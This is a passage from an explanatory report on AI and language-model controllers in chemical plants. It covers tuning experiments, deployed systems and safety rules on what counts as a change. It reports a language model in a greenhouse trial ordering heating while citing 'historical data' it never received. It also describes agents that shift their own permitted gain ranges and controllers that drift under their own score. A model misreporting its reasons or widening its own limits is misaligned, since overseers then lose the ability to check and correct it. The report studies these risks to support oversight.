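The researchers started every case with deliberately bad gains. In one case, the process had a dead time of 84 seconds and a time constant of 204 seconds. When the simulator raised the setpoint by one unit, the output overshot by 44.6% with the starting gains. A program summarised the response in eight numbers, and fixed rules added a diagnosis in words, such as too little damping. The prompt also contained the present gains, the dead time, the desired style of control and ten worked examples.

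DeepSeek-V4-Flash, one of two large models in the test, returned new gains, with the integral gain nearly halved, the proportional gain raised by 78% and the derivative gain unchanged. The simulator then repeated the setpoint change and ran for 4,000 seconds. To pass, a response must stay finite, settle within 5% of the setpoint, overshoot by less than 15% and end with an average error below 1%. The response with the new gains overshot by 5.6% and ended with no measurable error, so the program accepted them in the first round. After a failure, it would have sent the measured response back to the model and requested new gains, for up to eight rounds in all.

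| Source of the gains | K_p | K_i | K_d | Overshoot | Accumulated error | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting gains | 0.845 | 0.015 | 61.3 | 44.6% | 438 | Fails |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 1.500 | 0.008 | 61.3 | 5.6% | 237 | Passes |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 0.845 | 0.004 | 61.3 | 0.1% | 402 | Passes |
| Conventional tuning formula | 1.758 | 0.007 | 61.3 | 0.4% | 215 | Passes |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash with aggressive examples | 3.600 | 0.036 | 250 | 45.8% | 250 | Fails |

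The conventional formula did best here, but it needs a full model of the process, which the prompt did not contain. The last row shows the same DeepSeek model after the researchers replaced the ten examples with examples of fast, aggressive tuning. With these examples, the model did not find acceptable gains in eight rounds. Anyone who can edit the examples can therefore influence the gains without setting them directly.

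For the large models, the acceptance test covers only this one setpoint change and does not measure how close the loop is to instability, so it would not detect a thin margin. A calculation from the published numbers shows that the margin is comfortable with DeepSeek's accepted gains, because the process gain would have to rise about 4.3-fold before the loop became unstable.

Across all 200 cases, DeepSeek-V4-Flash found acceptable gains for 75% of the processes with one time constant and 79% of those with two. Qwen3.7-Plus did so for 89% and 77%. Qwen3-0.6B, a far smaller model, succeeded in 31 cases, but in 25 of them it had copied its gains from the examples. When it failed, it gave the same answer in every later round.

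Shou and colleagues then trained the small model on 40,000 solved examples, which raised its first-attempt success rate from 15.5% to 86.5%. Reinforcement learning raised it further to 94%. The reward was −1 for unstable gains, between −0.5 and 0 for stable gains that failed the test, and between 0.5 and 1 for gains that passed, so a fast response could not make up for instability.

However, too much reinforcement learning made the model worse. On a fixed set of 200 validation processes, a compressed version of the model scored 54.5% after 100 training steps but only 19% after 800. The researchers kept the version from step 100 and concluded that training reward alone was not a reliable basis for choosing a version. An AI controller that keeps adjusting a plant according to its own score could deteriorate in the same way, and nobody would know without a separate test that the controller does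 not optimise.

### Models that rewrite the objective or the permitted range

In *AI Control Scientist* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), the language model influences the parameters less directly. It writes a reward function and a search range, and a numerical optimiser chooses the parameters within that range that maximise the reward. After each round of simulations, the model receives the results and can rewrite both the function and the range.

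The researchers tested the system on 300 simulated cases, 50 for each of six types of process. It met the specification in 98% to 100% of cases for four of the types, 90% for unstable second-order processes and 74% for higher-order ones. A conventional tuning tool met it in 12% and 50% of cases for the last two types. When the researchers removed the optimiser and had the model write the parameters itself, the success rate fell sharply on the difficult processes.

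Rewriting the reward is fairly safe in this arrangement, because a design passes only if it meets the specification, and the tuning model cannot loosen the specification between rounds. But another language-model agent writes the specification from the user's request. If that agent misread a limit, every later step would test the design against the wrong number.

One published example also shows that a simulation can allow control inputs that would be impractical on real equipment. The accepted controller is reported to settle in 0.1 seconds, although the process takes about five seconds to settle by itself. Moving the process that fast would require an input hundreds of times larger than the one that later holds it in place, which few real valves or heaters could supply.

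*AgenticControl* (Narimani and Emami, 2025) describes a system closer to an agent that changes its own limits. It divides the design work among six language-model agents and tests each design in simulation, including on a motor and several balancing tasks. One agent must propose gains within stated ranges, but another, called the juror, can move those ranges when progress stalls.

On an inverted pendulum, the juror moved the ranges ten times in 44 iterations. The permitted range for the proportional gain shifted from 2–5 to 7–9, so no value in the final range was allowed at the start. The moves cut the mean squared error from 0.48 to 0.27, but the controller still overshot by 24% against a target of 10%. The system then switched to a different type of controller, which overshot by 4%.

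Moving these ranges was harmless and useful because they only guided a search before deployment. On a working reactor, a reviewed range would not protect anything if the AI controller could move it like this. The proposing agent could keep every write within the limit and still reach a gain of 8.5.

The targets were flexible as well, because a language model decided when a design was good enough. For the motor, it stopped after 27 iterations with an overshoot of 11% against a target of 10%, and a settling time of 3.8 seconds against a target of 3. An engineer might well have accepted this design too, but it would have failed the fixed test of Shou and colleagues.

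Neither system let the models change a sensor's range, offset or filter, so these experiments do not test the delusion-box problem.

### Writing to equipment while it runs

Two studies that Shou and colleagues summarise are the closest to self-modification in operation. Arif and Rahim (2025) had a language model adjust the PID parameters of a servo motor in real time, within safe ranges. Wen, Roberts and colleagues (2026) tested a model on a water tank. It failed when it controlled the tank directly, but improved the response when it adjusted the gains of a PID loop. Its gain updates became irregular, though, under sustained measurement drift.

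That last result is worrying for a plant, where sensors drift for months. If the reactor's thermometer drifts, the loop's tuning may still be good, and a model that responds by changing the gain adds a tuning fault to the sensor fault.

Pershing, Stone and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Enhanced Human-in-the-Loop MPC*, used a predictive controller to run the two heaters in a physical laboratory kit with two temperature sensors. When an operator typed a request in ordinary language, a 12-billion-parameter model translated it into changes to the controller's settings, including cost weights, heater limits and temperature bounds. The operator approved or refused each change with a "y" or an "n".

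The researchers demonstrated four kinds of request. To make one temperature respond faster, the model cut a time constant from 30 to 5 seconds, and the temperature overshot by about 3 °C. To prevent overshoot, it raised the time constants to 60 seconds. This prevented the overshoot but slowed the response. It also sent several commands that changed nothing. To smooth a heater's movements, it raised the penalty on movement from 0 to 10 and later to 20.

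The fourth request was to keep one temperature between 38 and 42 °C and its heater between 20% and 70%. The model wrote all four numbers correctly, and the heater stayed within its limits, but the temperature briefly exceeded 42 °C. The controller treats the heater limits as hard constraints but only penalizes temperatures outside the requested range. An operator who checked only the numbers would miss this difference, so a useful approval screen would have to show how the controller will use each value as well as the value itself.

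Each change took effect at the start of a new run, so even this experiment did not test a long series of changes to a running process. It shows that a language model can change a real controller's objective and constraints, and such changes are among the more consequential kinds of functional self-modification.

Vyas and Mercangöz (2025), in *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs*, used the same kind of heater kit, but their model set the heater power directly. It had no gains to change, so its writes were ordinary actions. The model had to hold the average temperature of two heaters at a target while a fan cooled one of them. Before a command reached the heaters, one agent checked whether it would bring the temperature closer to the target, and another checked that the power was between 0 and 0.3 watts. If either check failed, the proposal went back with comments.

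GPT-3.5 was less accurate than PID control, although the paper describes the result as similar. On the hardware, its average error was 1.03 °C, compared with 0.76 °C for PID. In a simulation of the equipment, the errors were 0.62 and 0.21 °C. The model also made basic mistakes in physics, such as ignoring heat losses. In one series of predictions, it was 3.3 °C too high after 30 seconds.

The system was also slow. Each decision on the hardware took 34 seconds on average and 73 seconds at worst, while the heaters stayed on and the readings went out of date. If the reactor were warming by 2 °C a minute, it would gain 1.1 °C during an average decision and 2.4 °C during the slowest. After a fixed number of attempts, the system applied the best command it had, even if no command had passed. Keeping the old value would be safer for a gain or an alarm limit.

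In the greenhouse experiment by Rasheed and colleagues, a database query failed and left the model without the past measurements it needed. The model still ordered 75% heating with the fan on, and cited "historical data" as the reason. The query log showed the failure, but a reviewer who read only the explanation might have approved the command, so a model's stated reason for a command is a poor substitute for testing it.

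### How much the check matters

*OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) compared several checks on the same simulated plant, a reactor followed by a distillation column. Language models responded to faults such as failed pumps and lost cooling. They could start standby pumps, change production rates and move setpoints within fixed ranges. They could set the reactor temperature between 325 and 340 K, and an interlock stopped the heating at 348 K. The models could not change that threshold or bypass any of the plant's eleven interlocks.

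Under the earlier criterion for setpoints, this is ordinary operation as long as the models change setpoints slowly enough for the loops to follow. The experiment is still useful for judging self-modification, because a plant would also need some check on changes to controller gains.

Without an AI controller, 18 of the 20 fault scenarios ended in a plant stop. With three of the four language models, the versions that checked proposed actions reduced this to between five and eight. In four of the scenarios, no single action that the researchers evaluated could have prevented a stop, so five stops may be close to the best possible result.

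The fourth model, Llama 3.2 3B, was the weakest, and its results depended heavily on the type of check:

| Check on the actions of Llama 3.2 3B | Plant stops in 20 scenarios |
|---|---|
| None, beyond whether the command could run | 13 |
| A language model as judge | 15 |
| Fixed rules on evidence, authority and procedures | 7 |

The difference between 13 and 15 could easily be chance, but the comparison gives no reason to think that asking another language model for its opinion protects a plant. The fixed rules prevented nearly half of the stops.

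The simulation made the task easier for the models in two ways. It paused while they made their decisions, and the check that predicted the consequences of an action used an exact copy of the plant. The interlocks also read the true simulated conditions, so a faulty pressure sensor could affect the control loop but not the interlocks. In a real plant, interlocks rely on sensors, which can fail.

*Safe integration of Large Language Models into industrial process control* (Schall, 2026) describes a system in which the language model only observes the plant and proposes actions, while ordinary programs verify and execute them. The verifier uses the piping and instrumentation diagram, a drawing that shows the plant's vessels, pipes, valves and sensors and how they connect. It checks that the named equipment exists, that the system can move it, and that the action agrees with the position the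 equipment takes on failure. It also checks what the action would affect downstream. A separate list forbids particular actions in each scenario.

In tests with 43 specially written proposals, the verifier caught every faulty one in the categories it covered. In a further 50 runs, language models made unsafe proposals 10% to 70% of the time, depending on the scenario, and the verifier again caught every one in those categories. All five scenarios were synthetic, and three were based on a standard simulated chemical plant.

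This is good evidence for using fixed checks, but only for the mistakes they cover. A piping diagram shows that the reactor's steam valve exists and which vessel it heats, but not that a gain of 7 would make the loop unstable or that an alarm limit of 168 °C leaves the operator too little time. To catch these mistakes, a plant would also need a stability test and a fixed list of reviewed ranges.

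### What short trials can show about long operation

The experiments show that language models can often find good gains for a single simulated loop, and that a fixed test can reject many of the bad ones. The success rates probably understate what is possible now, since several experiments used small or old models. Better models would make fewer bad proposals, but experiments this short would still not reveal slow failures.

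An AI controller that retunes the reactor every hour would make 8,760 proposals a year. If 6% were unacceptable, the rate for first proposals from the best model Shou and colleagues tested, about 526 would be bad. A check that catches 99% of them would still let about five through. To show with 95% confidence that a check misses fewer than one in a thousand, researchers would need to test it on about 3,000 representative bad proposals and see it catch them all, and no experiment in this section used nearly that many.

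Creep is harder to test because it builds up over a series of changes. Shou and colleagues started every case afresh and allowed at most eight rounds. With the 5% steps described earlier, the reactor's gain leaves its accepted range at the ninth write, so an eight-round test would end one write too early. The acceptance test is also based on each proposal's own response, not its distance from a baseline, so a long series of gains could pass one by one while the loop's stability margin shrank.

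Testing one loop at a time also leaves out the interactions between loops, filters and alarms. Vyas and Mercangöz simulated eight connected loops, but the models could not retune them. Shou and colleagues list other factors their tests left out, including measurement noise, valve limits, and differences between the process model and the real process.

A longer test could be run in simulation, since one round of the 200 cases already covers about nine days of simulated time and a year is only about 40 times that. Researchers could run one plant for a simulated year with drifting sensors, fouled equipment and a changing steam supply, let the AI controller write new settings every hour, and compare them with the original baseline every simulated week. They could also give some controllers access to the filters, alarm limits and permitted ranges, and see whether those settings gradually shift.

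## What AI controllers in working plants are allowed to write

At a chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, an AI controller has operated two valves for more than four years, far longer than any of the laboratory trials lasted. Most public accounts of working systems come from the companies that make or use them, so they are better evidence of what a system can write than of how well it performs. Four questions help compare the systems. Does the system write valve positions, setpoints, gains or limits? Does its model change while in service? Who sets its bounds, and can the system change them? What remains in the plant after someone switches it off?

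### How the Yokkaichi controller reached the valves

The plant belongs to ENEOS Materials, a maker of synthetic rubber. One of its distillation columns purifies butadiene, a raw material for rubber, by separating it from substances with similar boiling points. The liquid level in the column must stay steady while the feed, the weather and the supply of waste heat all vary. Conventional controllers had not managed this, so operators adjusted two valves by hand about every 15 minutes, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*. (Yokogawa, which makes the AI controller, sponsored the article.)

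Yokogawa built a simulator of the column and had a reinforcement-learning algorithm practise on it. A Yokogawa vice president says in Chemical Processing's *Full-Scale Distillation Control Project Demonstrates Process Autonomy Using Artificial Intelligence* that this took about 30 learning trials. Engineers then tested the model on past and live plant data. Yokogawa (2022) reports that they checked, among other things, how it handled problems and whether veteran operators were satisfied with its instructions. If its behaviour was hard to explain, they went back to training.

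For the next six months the model only recommended valve positions. Operators reviewed them and typed the ones they accepted into the control system. According to case records from Japan's Fire and Disaster Management Agency (FDMA), the software at this stage calculated values within a range that the equipment's safety specifications allowed.

The six months gave operators time to learn how the model behaved, but they were only a partial test. Operators could skip any move that looked odd, so the column may never have run for long on the model's decisions alone.

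Direct control began on 17 January 2022 and lasted 35 days, until a scheduled maintenance shutdown, passing the 30 days the companies had set as the mark of success. According to Control Global, a manager at ENEOS Materials told a Yokogawa users' conference that there was no manual takeover and no off-spec product. But in Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, one employee recalls that operators phoned several times during the 35 days to ask if they could stop the AI, because it moved the valves in ways they had not thought of. A stop button offers less protection if operators feel they need permission to press it.

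### The year-long trial and the question of retraining

After the shutdown the controller returned to service and ran the column for most of a year, while outside temperatures varied by about 40 °C. Yokogawa (2023) reported a 40% cut in steam use compared with manual control, and ENEOS Materials formally adopted the system that March. The 40% refers to the steam the plant had previously used to maintain the liquid level. Because the comparison is with the plant's own past, modifications during the shutdown could account for part of the saving.

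Yokogawa's statements about the model itself do not quite agree. The 2023 announcement credits it with being robust enough to stay in use after those modifications. But in the later customer story, a new version with "even higher stability" began operation in April 2022, after Yokogawa had revised the model using ENEOS's data. Donepudi, Wicmandy and colleagues (2025), in *Smart control, real impact*, write that the model needed no retraining after the restart, yet they also compare the algorithm to an engineer who is "constantly learning". (All of them work for Yokogawa or its subsidiary KBC.)

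The model probably does not learn while it controls the column, and is instead occasionally replaced by engineers. Plant staff have described building a new version and planning to go back to the present one if the new one doesn't work. If so, every change of policy has a date and a previous version to compare it with, which makes creep in the model itself much easier to prevent.

### What it can write, and what stops it

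The controller writes valve positions. In a Chemical Processing interview, *AI Technology Autonomously Optimizes Complex Chemical Processes* (2025), a Yokogawa consultant recalls that operators had been adjusting a setpoint, but Yokogawa's detailed record of the trial and the operators' account both refer to the valves. The AI controls the equipment without an intervening PI formula, so it has more direct authority than a controller that writes setpoints.

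Yet these writes are ordinary actions. Each one changes the state of the column and lasts until the next write. None of these accounts describes the AI writing gains, alarm limits, trip thresholds or its own bounds. The best-documented case of an AI controlling a chemical plant is therefore not functional self-modification.

Rule-based limits constrain the AI's output, and the plant's existing alarms and interlocks stay active. The ENEOS manager's principle was that "the AI model was never the only safety barrier". The Yokogawa consultant also describes boundaries, but these are set during training, when the algorithm loses points as it moves away from the desired outcome. Such penalties make the model less likely to choose a bad action, but only a limit in separate software still blocks that action if the training went wrong.

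Operators can stop the AI and go back to conventional control. The last valve positions presumably stay until someone changes them, but there are no altered gains or limits to restore. But conventional control had never handled these two valves well, so with the AI off, operators must again adjust them by hand every 15 minutes, which they may not have practised for years.

### From a separate computer into the control system

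Donepudi and colleagues describe an arrangement in which the AI runs on its own station and exchanges values with the control system over a standard data link. Yokogawa has since made the AI a standard function of its new CENTUM control system release, where it runs inside the field controller, the computer that also runs the ordinary loops. Le Fil IA's *L'IA de conduite de Yokogawa devient une fonction standard de CENTUM* (2026), a software-written summary of another outlet's report, dates the change to 19 November 2026. Yokogawa has installed more than 30,000 CENTUM systems since 1975.

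When the AI controller runs on a separate station, engineers can limit what passes over the link, for example to two valve positions. A block inside the field controller runs next to the gains and alarm limits of other loops, so more depends on how engineers configure its permissions. The release also includes a soft sensor, software that estimates a concentration or product quality from temperatures, pressures and flows. Retraining a soft sensor changes a reading without anyone touching an instrument, much as a new offset does.

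A Yokogawa executive said in Hydrocarbon Processing's *Digital Feature* (2023) that the company also offers the AI for small edge controllers, with control cycles as short as 0.01 seconds. An AI that wrote setpoints that fast could replace the control law of almost any loop below it.

In other plants, AI control extends beyond a single column. At Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, several coordinated agents control the unit that removes acid gases. Yokogawa (2025) reported that, in early results, the unit used 10% to 15% less steam and amine (the liquid that absorbs the gases) and about 5% less power. A detailed evaluation was still under way.

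### Thirteen valves at Kawasaki

ENEOS Corporation, from the same group, runs a different AI system at its Kawasaki refinery, which it developed with the Japanese company Preferred Networks. The AI has adjusted nine valves at once in a butadiene unit since January 2023, according to a Preferred Networks announcement from that year. In January 2024 the companies extended the method to a crude oil distillation unit with 13 valves and up to 930 sensors, according to Preferred Networks' *ENEOS and PFN Begin World's First AI-Based Autonomous Operation* (2024). ENEOS's *Automatic plant operation by Artificial Intelligence (AI)* lists both units as in regular operation.

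FDMA's records list two safety requirements for the design. The AI's output must stay within a range of allowable safe operation, and the system must tell operators when the plant has moved outside the conditions on which the AI was trained. The second requirement addresses the problem that destroyed the X-15, where a gain within its permitted range became dangerous because the air had changed. Because this requires detecting unfamiliar conditions, the records also include a cap on how often the system misclassifies them as familiar. These were goals for the developers, and the records give no measured error rate.

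### The Borouge pilot

The petrochemical company Borouge tested a Honeywell AI agent at its Ruwais complex in Abu Dhabi. *Industrial AI Is Ready for More Authority* (Ford, 2026) reports that the agent identified and corrected abnormal situations "with minimal operator oversight". Ford, who writes for Honeywell, describes a progression from informing operators to running a closed loop, and places the pilot at the closed-loop end. He also argues that plants need explicit rules for what an AI may recommend, what it may execute, and when people take precedence.

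Neither Ford's article nor the product announcement, Honeywell (2026), names a variable that the agent wrote. "Correcting an abnormal situation" could mean lowering a setpoint, which is ordinary operation, or changing a mode or an alarm limit, which is not. Neither account states who set the agent's bounds in the pilot or whether its model changed during that time.

The published benefits are projections. PROCESS Worldwide's *Borouge Completes Proof of Concept for AI-Powered Autonomous Operations* reports a "potential" to raise efficiency by up to 20%, cut downtime by 20% and lower operating costs by up to 15%.

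Honeywell says the platform predicted alarm incidents an average of 5 to 10 minutes ahead in several pilots. Early warning is useful, but it makes an agent's actions harder to judge. If the heated reactor were about to warm at a steady 2 °C a minute, a prediction five minutes before the 160 °C alarm would come while the reading was still a normal 150 °C. If the agent cut the steam then, an operator would see nothing wrong with the reactor.

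### Supervisors that write setpoints

Google's data centres provided an early example of a learned supervisor. In 2016 Google's AI laboratory DeepMind reported that acting on a model's recommendations had cut the energy used for cooling by up to 40%. Two years later Google let the system act directly. Every five minutes it read the sensors, chose cooling actions and sent them to the local control system, which checked them against its own constraints. Operators could switch from AI mode to conventional rules at any time. The savings grew from 12% to about 30% over nine months, which Google attributed to additional data, so this model apparently did change in service. In 2022 DeepMind and Google reported savings of about 9% and 13% from live trials with the equipment company Trane at two other sites.

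Imubit's *Process control with AI, from APC to closed loop* describes a commercial AI controller for process plants. The company builds a model of each plant from its operating records, then trains the controller on that model by reinforcement learning. The controller writes setpoints to the existing control system, or to a predictive controller where the plant has one. Imubit says more than 100 of its closed-loop controllers are in service worldwide.

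An Imubit controller at first only recommends moves. Plant management allows it to write them only after operators are trained, interlocks are in place, and staff have closed the open items from the management-of-change review. Plant engineers set its limits, and operators can take it out of service at any time. After that one review, the controller changes setpoints continuously without a review of each write. This seems reasonable as long as the limits and the model don't change after the review. Imubit points out that conventional models become inaccurate as catalysts age and equipment fouls, but does not say how often it updates its own model or whether an update requires a new review.

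After an AI controller is switched off, its last setpoint may stay in force, depending on the loop's mode. An operator then has to decide whether that setpoint still makes sense.

### Software that proposes wider limits

Some of Honeywell's tools for predictive controllers come closer to functional self-modification than anything at Yokkaichi. In Control Global's *AI reduces time-to-value in advanced process control*, Honeywell's Jaideep Bhattacharya describes an assistant that lists five possible remedies when a controller reaches a hard constraint. The remedies are ranked by their effect on the controller's objective, and one may be to widen a limit. In his example, the software suggests raising a reflux limit to 250, and the operator enters 240 instead. When the operator presses "accept", the new limit goes into the running controller.

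The software cannot widen the limit alone, but it bases its request on a calculation of what the limit costs, which does not consider why an engineer set it. The operator on shift approves the change, and if nobody compares the new value with the original, a series of approvals could gradually move the limit away from its original value. Many predictive controllers also have a wider set of engineering limits that operators cannot change, and these would stop the drift.

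Honeywell is developing an agent that recommends new high and low limits to the operator when the feed changes. The agent searches the plant's records for periods with similar conditions and takes the limits from the one that performed best. Bhattacharya says that process engineers would no longer need to adjust limits by hand, and that early tests suggest yield gains of up to 3%.

Temporary exceptions could become permanent under this design. Suppose an operator raises the reactor's upper setpoint limit from 155 to 158 °C for one afternoon, and production is unusually good. The agent may later select that afternoon as the best match and recommend 158 °C again. One profitable afternoon without an accident is weak evidence that the higher limit is safe, and the search would probably never select the afternoons when a higher limit caused trouble.

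Another Honeywell tool supervises several predictive controllers, using a prediction model that adapts while in service. Operators validate the targets it calculates before those targets reach the lower layers. However, they cannot tell from a target such as 152 °C alone whether the model has changed since engineers reviewed it.

### Alarm limits and loop tuning

Plants also use software to manage alarms. *Emerson Helps Romanian Refinery Cut DCS Alarm Volumes by More Than 95%* (Automation World, 2026) describes how the refinery, Rompetrol Rafinare, used an Emerson product to reduce nuisance alarms. A cut that large could make the remaining alarms far easier to notice, but the count alone doesn't show whether the work was careful or resembled the alarm reduction that preceded the Kuraray fire. That depends on whether every hazard still triggers an alarm early enough for someone to respond.

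A different approach leaves the alarm limits alone. ControlRooms, a software company, sells AI models that learn the normal pattern across thousands of process variables and report departures from it. Chemical Online's *ControlRooms Unveils First Agentic Troubleshooting System For Chemical & Energy Operations* describes this as augmenting fixed alarm thresholds. If the models miss something, the existing alarms still work. However, a model that regularly relearned the normal pattern from recent data could start to classify a slow drift as normal and not report it.

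Automatic loop tuning is much older. With an autotuner like Åström's, a person starts each tuning run, so they know when the gains will change. Foxboro's EXACT controller, from the 1980s, retuned its loop continuously by analysing how the loop recovered from disturbances. Engineers could cap how far its settings moved from their starting values, so they approved a range in advance instead of each new gain.

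Language-model agents seem to have less authority so far. Krans and Idzikowski (2026) report in *Agentic AI in OT* that most industrial deployments of agents still only monitor equipment and notify people, and regard agents that rewrite control logic in real time as a longer-term prospect. They also warn that engineers and operators are trying out AI tools on their own, often without clear rules. Published product descriptions would not reveal such use.

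### The systems compared

| System | What it writes | Model in service | Who sets the bounds | What remains after switch-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yokogawa at Yokkaichi | Two valve positions | Apparently frozen between versions | People, through rule-based limits | Last valve positions, then control by hand |
| Preferred Networks at Kawasaki | 9 valves on one unit, 13 on another | Unclear | Developers, from the range of safe operation | Unclear |
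| Honeywell at Borouge | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Google's cooling system (2018) | Cooling actions | Improved with new data | Data-centre operators | Conventional rules take over |
| Imubit | Setpoints | Trained in simulation; later updates unclear | Plant engineers | Possibly the last setpoints |
| Honeywell's tools for predictive controllers | Targets and, after an operator accepts, limits | One prediction model adapts | Operators, on the software's advice | Probably the accepted limits |

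Autonomy is a poor guide to self-modification in these systems. The Yokkaichi controller moves valves without human approval but does not change the plant's settings. Honeywell's assistant needs a person's approval for every change, but those changes can persist and affect everything the controller does later.

### What the public accounts leave out

Yokogawa, Preferred Networks, Honeywell and Imubit describe how people approved their systems, but none of the accounts discussed here includes a log of how much any limit, target or model has changed since approval. At Yokkaichi, for example, people could have widened the rule-based limits several times since 2022, as people raised the probes at Taum Sauk, and the published results would look the same.

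It would also help to know how often a limit blocked the AI's attempted writes. A controller that reaches its output limit once a month and one that is held at its limit for a third of every day could both have a clean safety record. In the second case, the limit determines the output for much of the day, so widening it would be a much bigger change.

Failures are harder still to assess. The ENEOS manager reports more than four years without "model-related problems", but the account does not define the term or count the times operators switched the AI off after the first 35 days. Even with no failures, four years on one column is a small sample. If failures occur independently at a constant rate, four years without one rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about 0.75 a year, or one failure every 16 months. A year without failures on 100 similar controllers would lower that bound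 to 0.03 a year for each controller. Imubit has enough controllers in service to publish such a figure if it counts failures the same way at every plant.

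## What safety rules treat as a change

Operators adjust a plant all day, and engineers occasionally change what operators are allowed to adjust. Regulators and standards committees therefore had to distinguish operation from modification long before any AI controller changed a plant's settings. They wrote their rules mostly for people. The rules are a guide to which changes experienced engineers want someone else to check, but not to how much an AI controller can safely do unchecked.

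### The US rule on management of change

The main US rule, 29 CFR 1910.119, covers plants that hold large amounts of dangerous chemicals. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) published it in OSHA's *Process Safety Management of Highly Hazardous Chemicals; Explosives and Blasting Agents* (1992). It requires management of change, a formal review before anyone alters the process chemicals, technology, equipment or procedures, or facilities that affect a hazardous process. The employer must consider the technical reason for the change, its effect on safety and health, any new operating procedures, how long the change will last, and who has to authorise it. The people who run the process must learn of the change before they start it up again, and the employer must update the plant's documents to match. (A hydroelectric plant like Taum Sauk, with its scattered change records,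 is outside this rule.)

In the OSHA memorandum *Management of Organizational Change*, Fairfax (2009) explains that the requirement applies only to changes that affect safety in these processes, but that staffing changes can be among them. If a company installs an AI controller and then cuts the number of operators on a shift, the cut may need a review even if no one has changed a setpoint, alarm limit or tuning value.

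The rule exempts "replacement in kind". According to SAFTENG's *Replacement in Kind… is it really?*, OSHA and the Environmental Protection Agency define this as a replacement that satisfies the design specification, but chose not to define "change" itself. The exemption works better for hardware than for stored numbers. A new steam valve with the same materials, pressure rating and temperature rating as the old one needs no review. But whether changing a gain from 2 to 2.5 counts as replacement in kind depends on whether the design specification gives a single value or a range, and there may be no specification for gains.

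OSHA's non-binding advice in an appendix to the rule is more specific. It describes a change as any modification to equipment, procedures, raw materials or processing conditions that is not a replacement in kind, and its examples include revisions to computer programs and changes to alarms and interlocks. Installing an AI controller that writes to the plant would therefore need a review. Deciding which of the controller's later writes also need one is harder.

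### Moving a setpoint and moving its limit

In a training exercise for the US Energy Department, trainers from Sandia National Laboratories list ten cases and ask whether each is a change or a replacement in kind. The last case is "Changing a process setpoint within previously established safe operating limits." The exercise appears in *Management of Change* (2011), a set of slides for a course in Bangkok.

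The slides don't include an answer, and neither label fits well, because moving a setpoint doesn't replace anything. But the trainers teach that a change either shifts the bounds of normal operation or puts the plant into an abnormal situation. Moving the reactor's setpoint from 150 to 153 °C normally does neither, since the permitted band is 145 to 155 °C. Raising the top of the band to 158 °C does shift the bounds, and the slides list "control / limit changes" among the types that a plant must always manage. OSHA's appendix similarly says that operators need flexibility to work within the established limits, but that operating outside them requires a written review.

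This division of labour is sensible because somebody reviews the range once, and operators can then use any value in it without asking again. But it depends on the plant still being in the condition the reviewers assumed.

CSB's *Management of Change*, a 2001 safety bulletin, describes what can happen when a plant does not treat a change as one. In November 1998 a storm cut the power at the Equilon refinery in Anacortes, Washington, and left a large drum partly filled with hot, tarry oil. About 37 hours after the power failed, staff decided the drum was cool enough to open. The sensors on its outside read about 230 °F, compared with 800 °F for a typical full drum. But only the material next to the wall had cooled, and the core would have needed weeks. When the workers opened the drum, hot vapour escaped and caught fire, killing six people.

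Nobody had altered a limit or installed new equipment. The CSB concluded that management of change should also cover abnormal situations and departures from standard operating conditions, and that staff need well-defined limits to recognise when a review is necessary. An AI controller's setpoint of 150 °C could therefore need a review if, for example, the reactor contains an unusual feed. The stored band does not show this, as with the X-15's gain limits.

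### Alarm limits and deadbands

Two closely related standards cover alarms, the US ISA-18.2 and the international IEC 62682. ISA-18.2 appeared in 2009, formed the basis of IEC 62682 in 2014, and was revised in 2016 (Alford et al., 2019, *Applying Alarm Management*). The current edition of IEC 62682, *Management of alarm systems for the process industries*, dates from 2022.

Under these standards, engineers decide which alarms a plant needs, document the reason for each one, and work out its limit and priority. The deadband and any delay are also part of the alarm's design. Later alterations go through management of change, and audits check the system. ISA-18.2 also requires the plant to keep its approved settings in a master alarm database, which is in effect a baseline. Raising the reactor's high alarm from 160 to 162 °C or widening its deadband from 2 to 15 °C therefore counts as a change.

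The standards allow software to alter alarms. The design stage includes "programmatic changes", such as a program turning off a low-temperature alarm during startup. Engineers can approve this kind of rule in advance because they know when it will act and what it will do. An AI controller that chooses new limits from experience may have no rule simple enough to approve this way, so engineers would have to approve a range of limits or each new value.

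### Trips, bypasses and write protection

IEC 61511 is the main standard for separate safety systems. The 2004 US version, quoted in the textbook *Safety Instrumented Systems*, requires a plant to have procedures for documenting, reviewing and approving every modification to the safety system except like-for-like replacements. Small changes are not exempt, so even moving the reactor's trip from 170 to 171 °C requires approval.

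According to the clauses reproduced in Schneider Electric's *Triconex Safety View*, the standard allows a process to keep running with a safety device in bypass only if a hazard analysis has found that other measures reduce the risk enough. Operators must know what to do before and during the bypass, and how long it may last. For example, if a technician bypasses the reactor's trip for two hours of testing, a second person might watch an independent thermometer and be ready to close the steam valve. An AI controller that set the same bypass would also have to arrange for that person.

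The 2003 edition of the standard, IEC's *Functional safety*, also says that the operator's interface must not be able to change the safety program. Staff may enable write access only through a separate engineering interface with security measures and documentation. Kenexis, a safety consultancy, points out that this interface is usually a personal computer, from which an engineer can write and download the safety controller's code and change the controller's configuration. If an AI agent can log in to that computer, the separation between control and protection depends on what the agent does there.

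*Examples of Changes that Should Be Considered for Inclusion*, a list from an OSHA-funded training project, goes further than the regulation. Besides changes to controls, interlocks and process limits, it includes changes to the management-of-change procedure itself. If a plant's procedure allows an AI controller to move the setpoint by up to 5 °C, raising that allowance to 8 °C would count as a change even before the controller used it. The list ends with anything that "feels" like a change, which is good advice for people but doesn't help when an AI controller writes a value and nobody is watching.

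### Machines that change their own settings

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, contains the closest legal counterpart to functional self-modification. The manufacturer must establish the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment. The control system must prevent modifications to "settings or rules" generated by the machine or an operator, including during any learning phase, if those modifications could lead to a hazardous situation.

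This test depends on a modification's consequences, so it applies to gains, filter constants and trip thresholds alike, whether or not the AI's weights have changed. But someone has to work out beforehand which modifications could be hazardous. For the reactor, a designer could show that a gain of 7 makes the loop unstable and block that value. Blocking every hazardous combination of gain, filter and alarm limit would take far more analysis.

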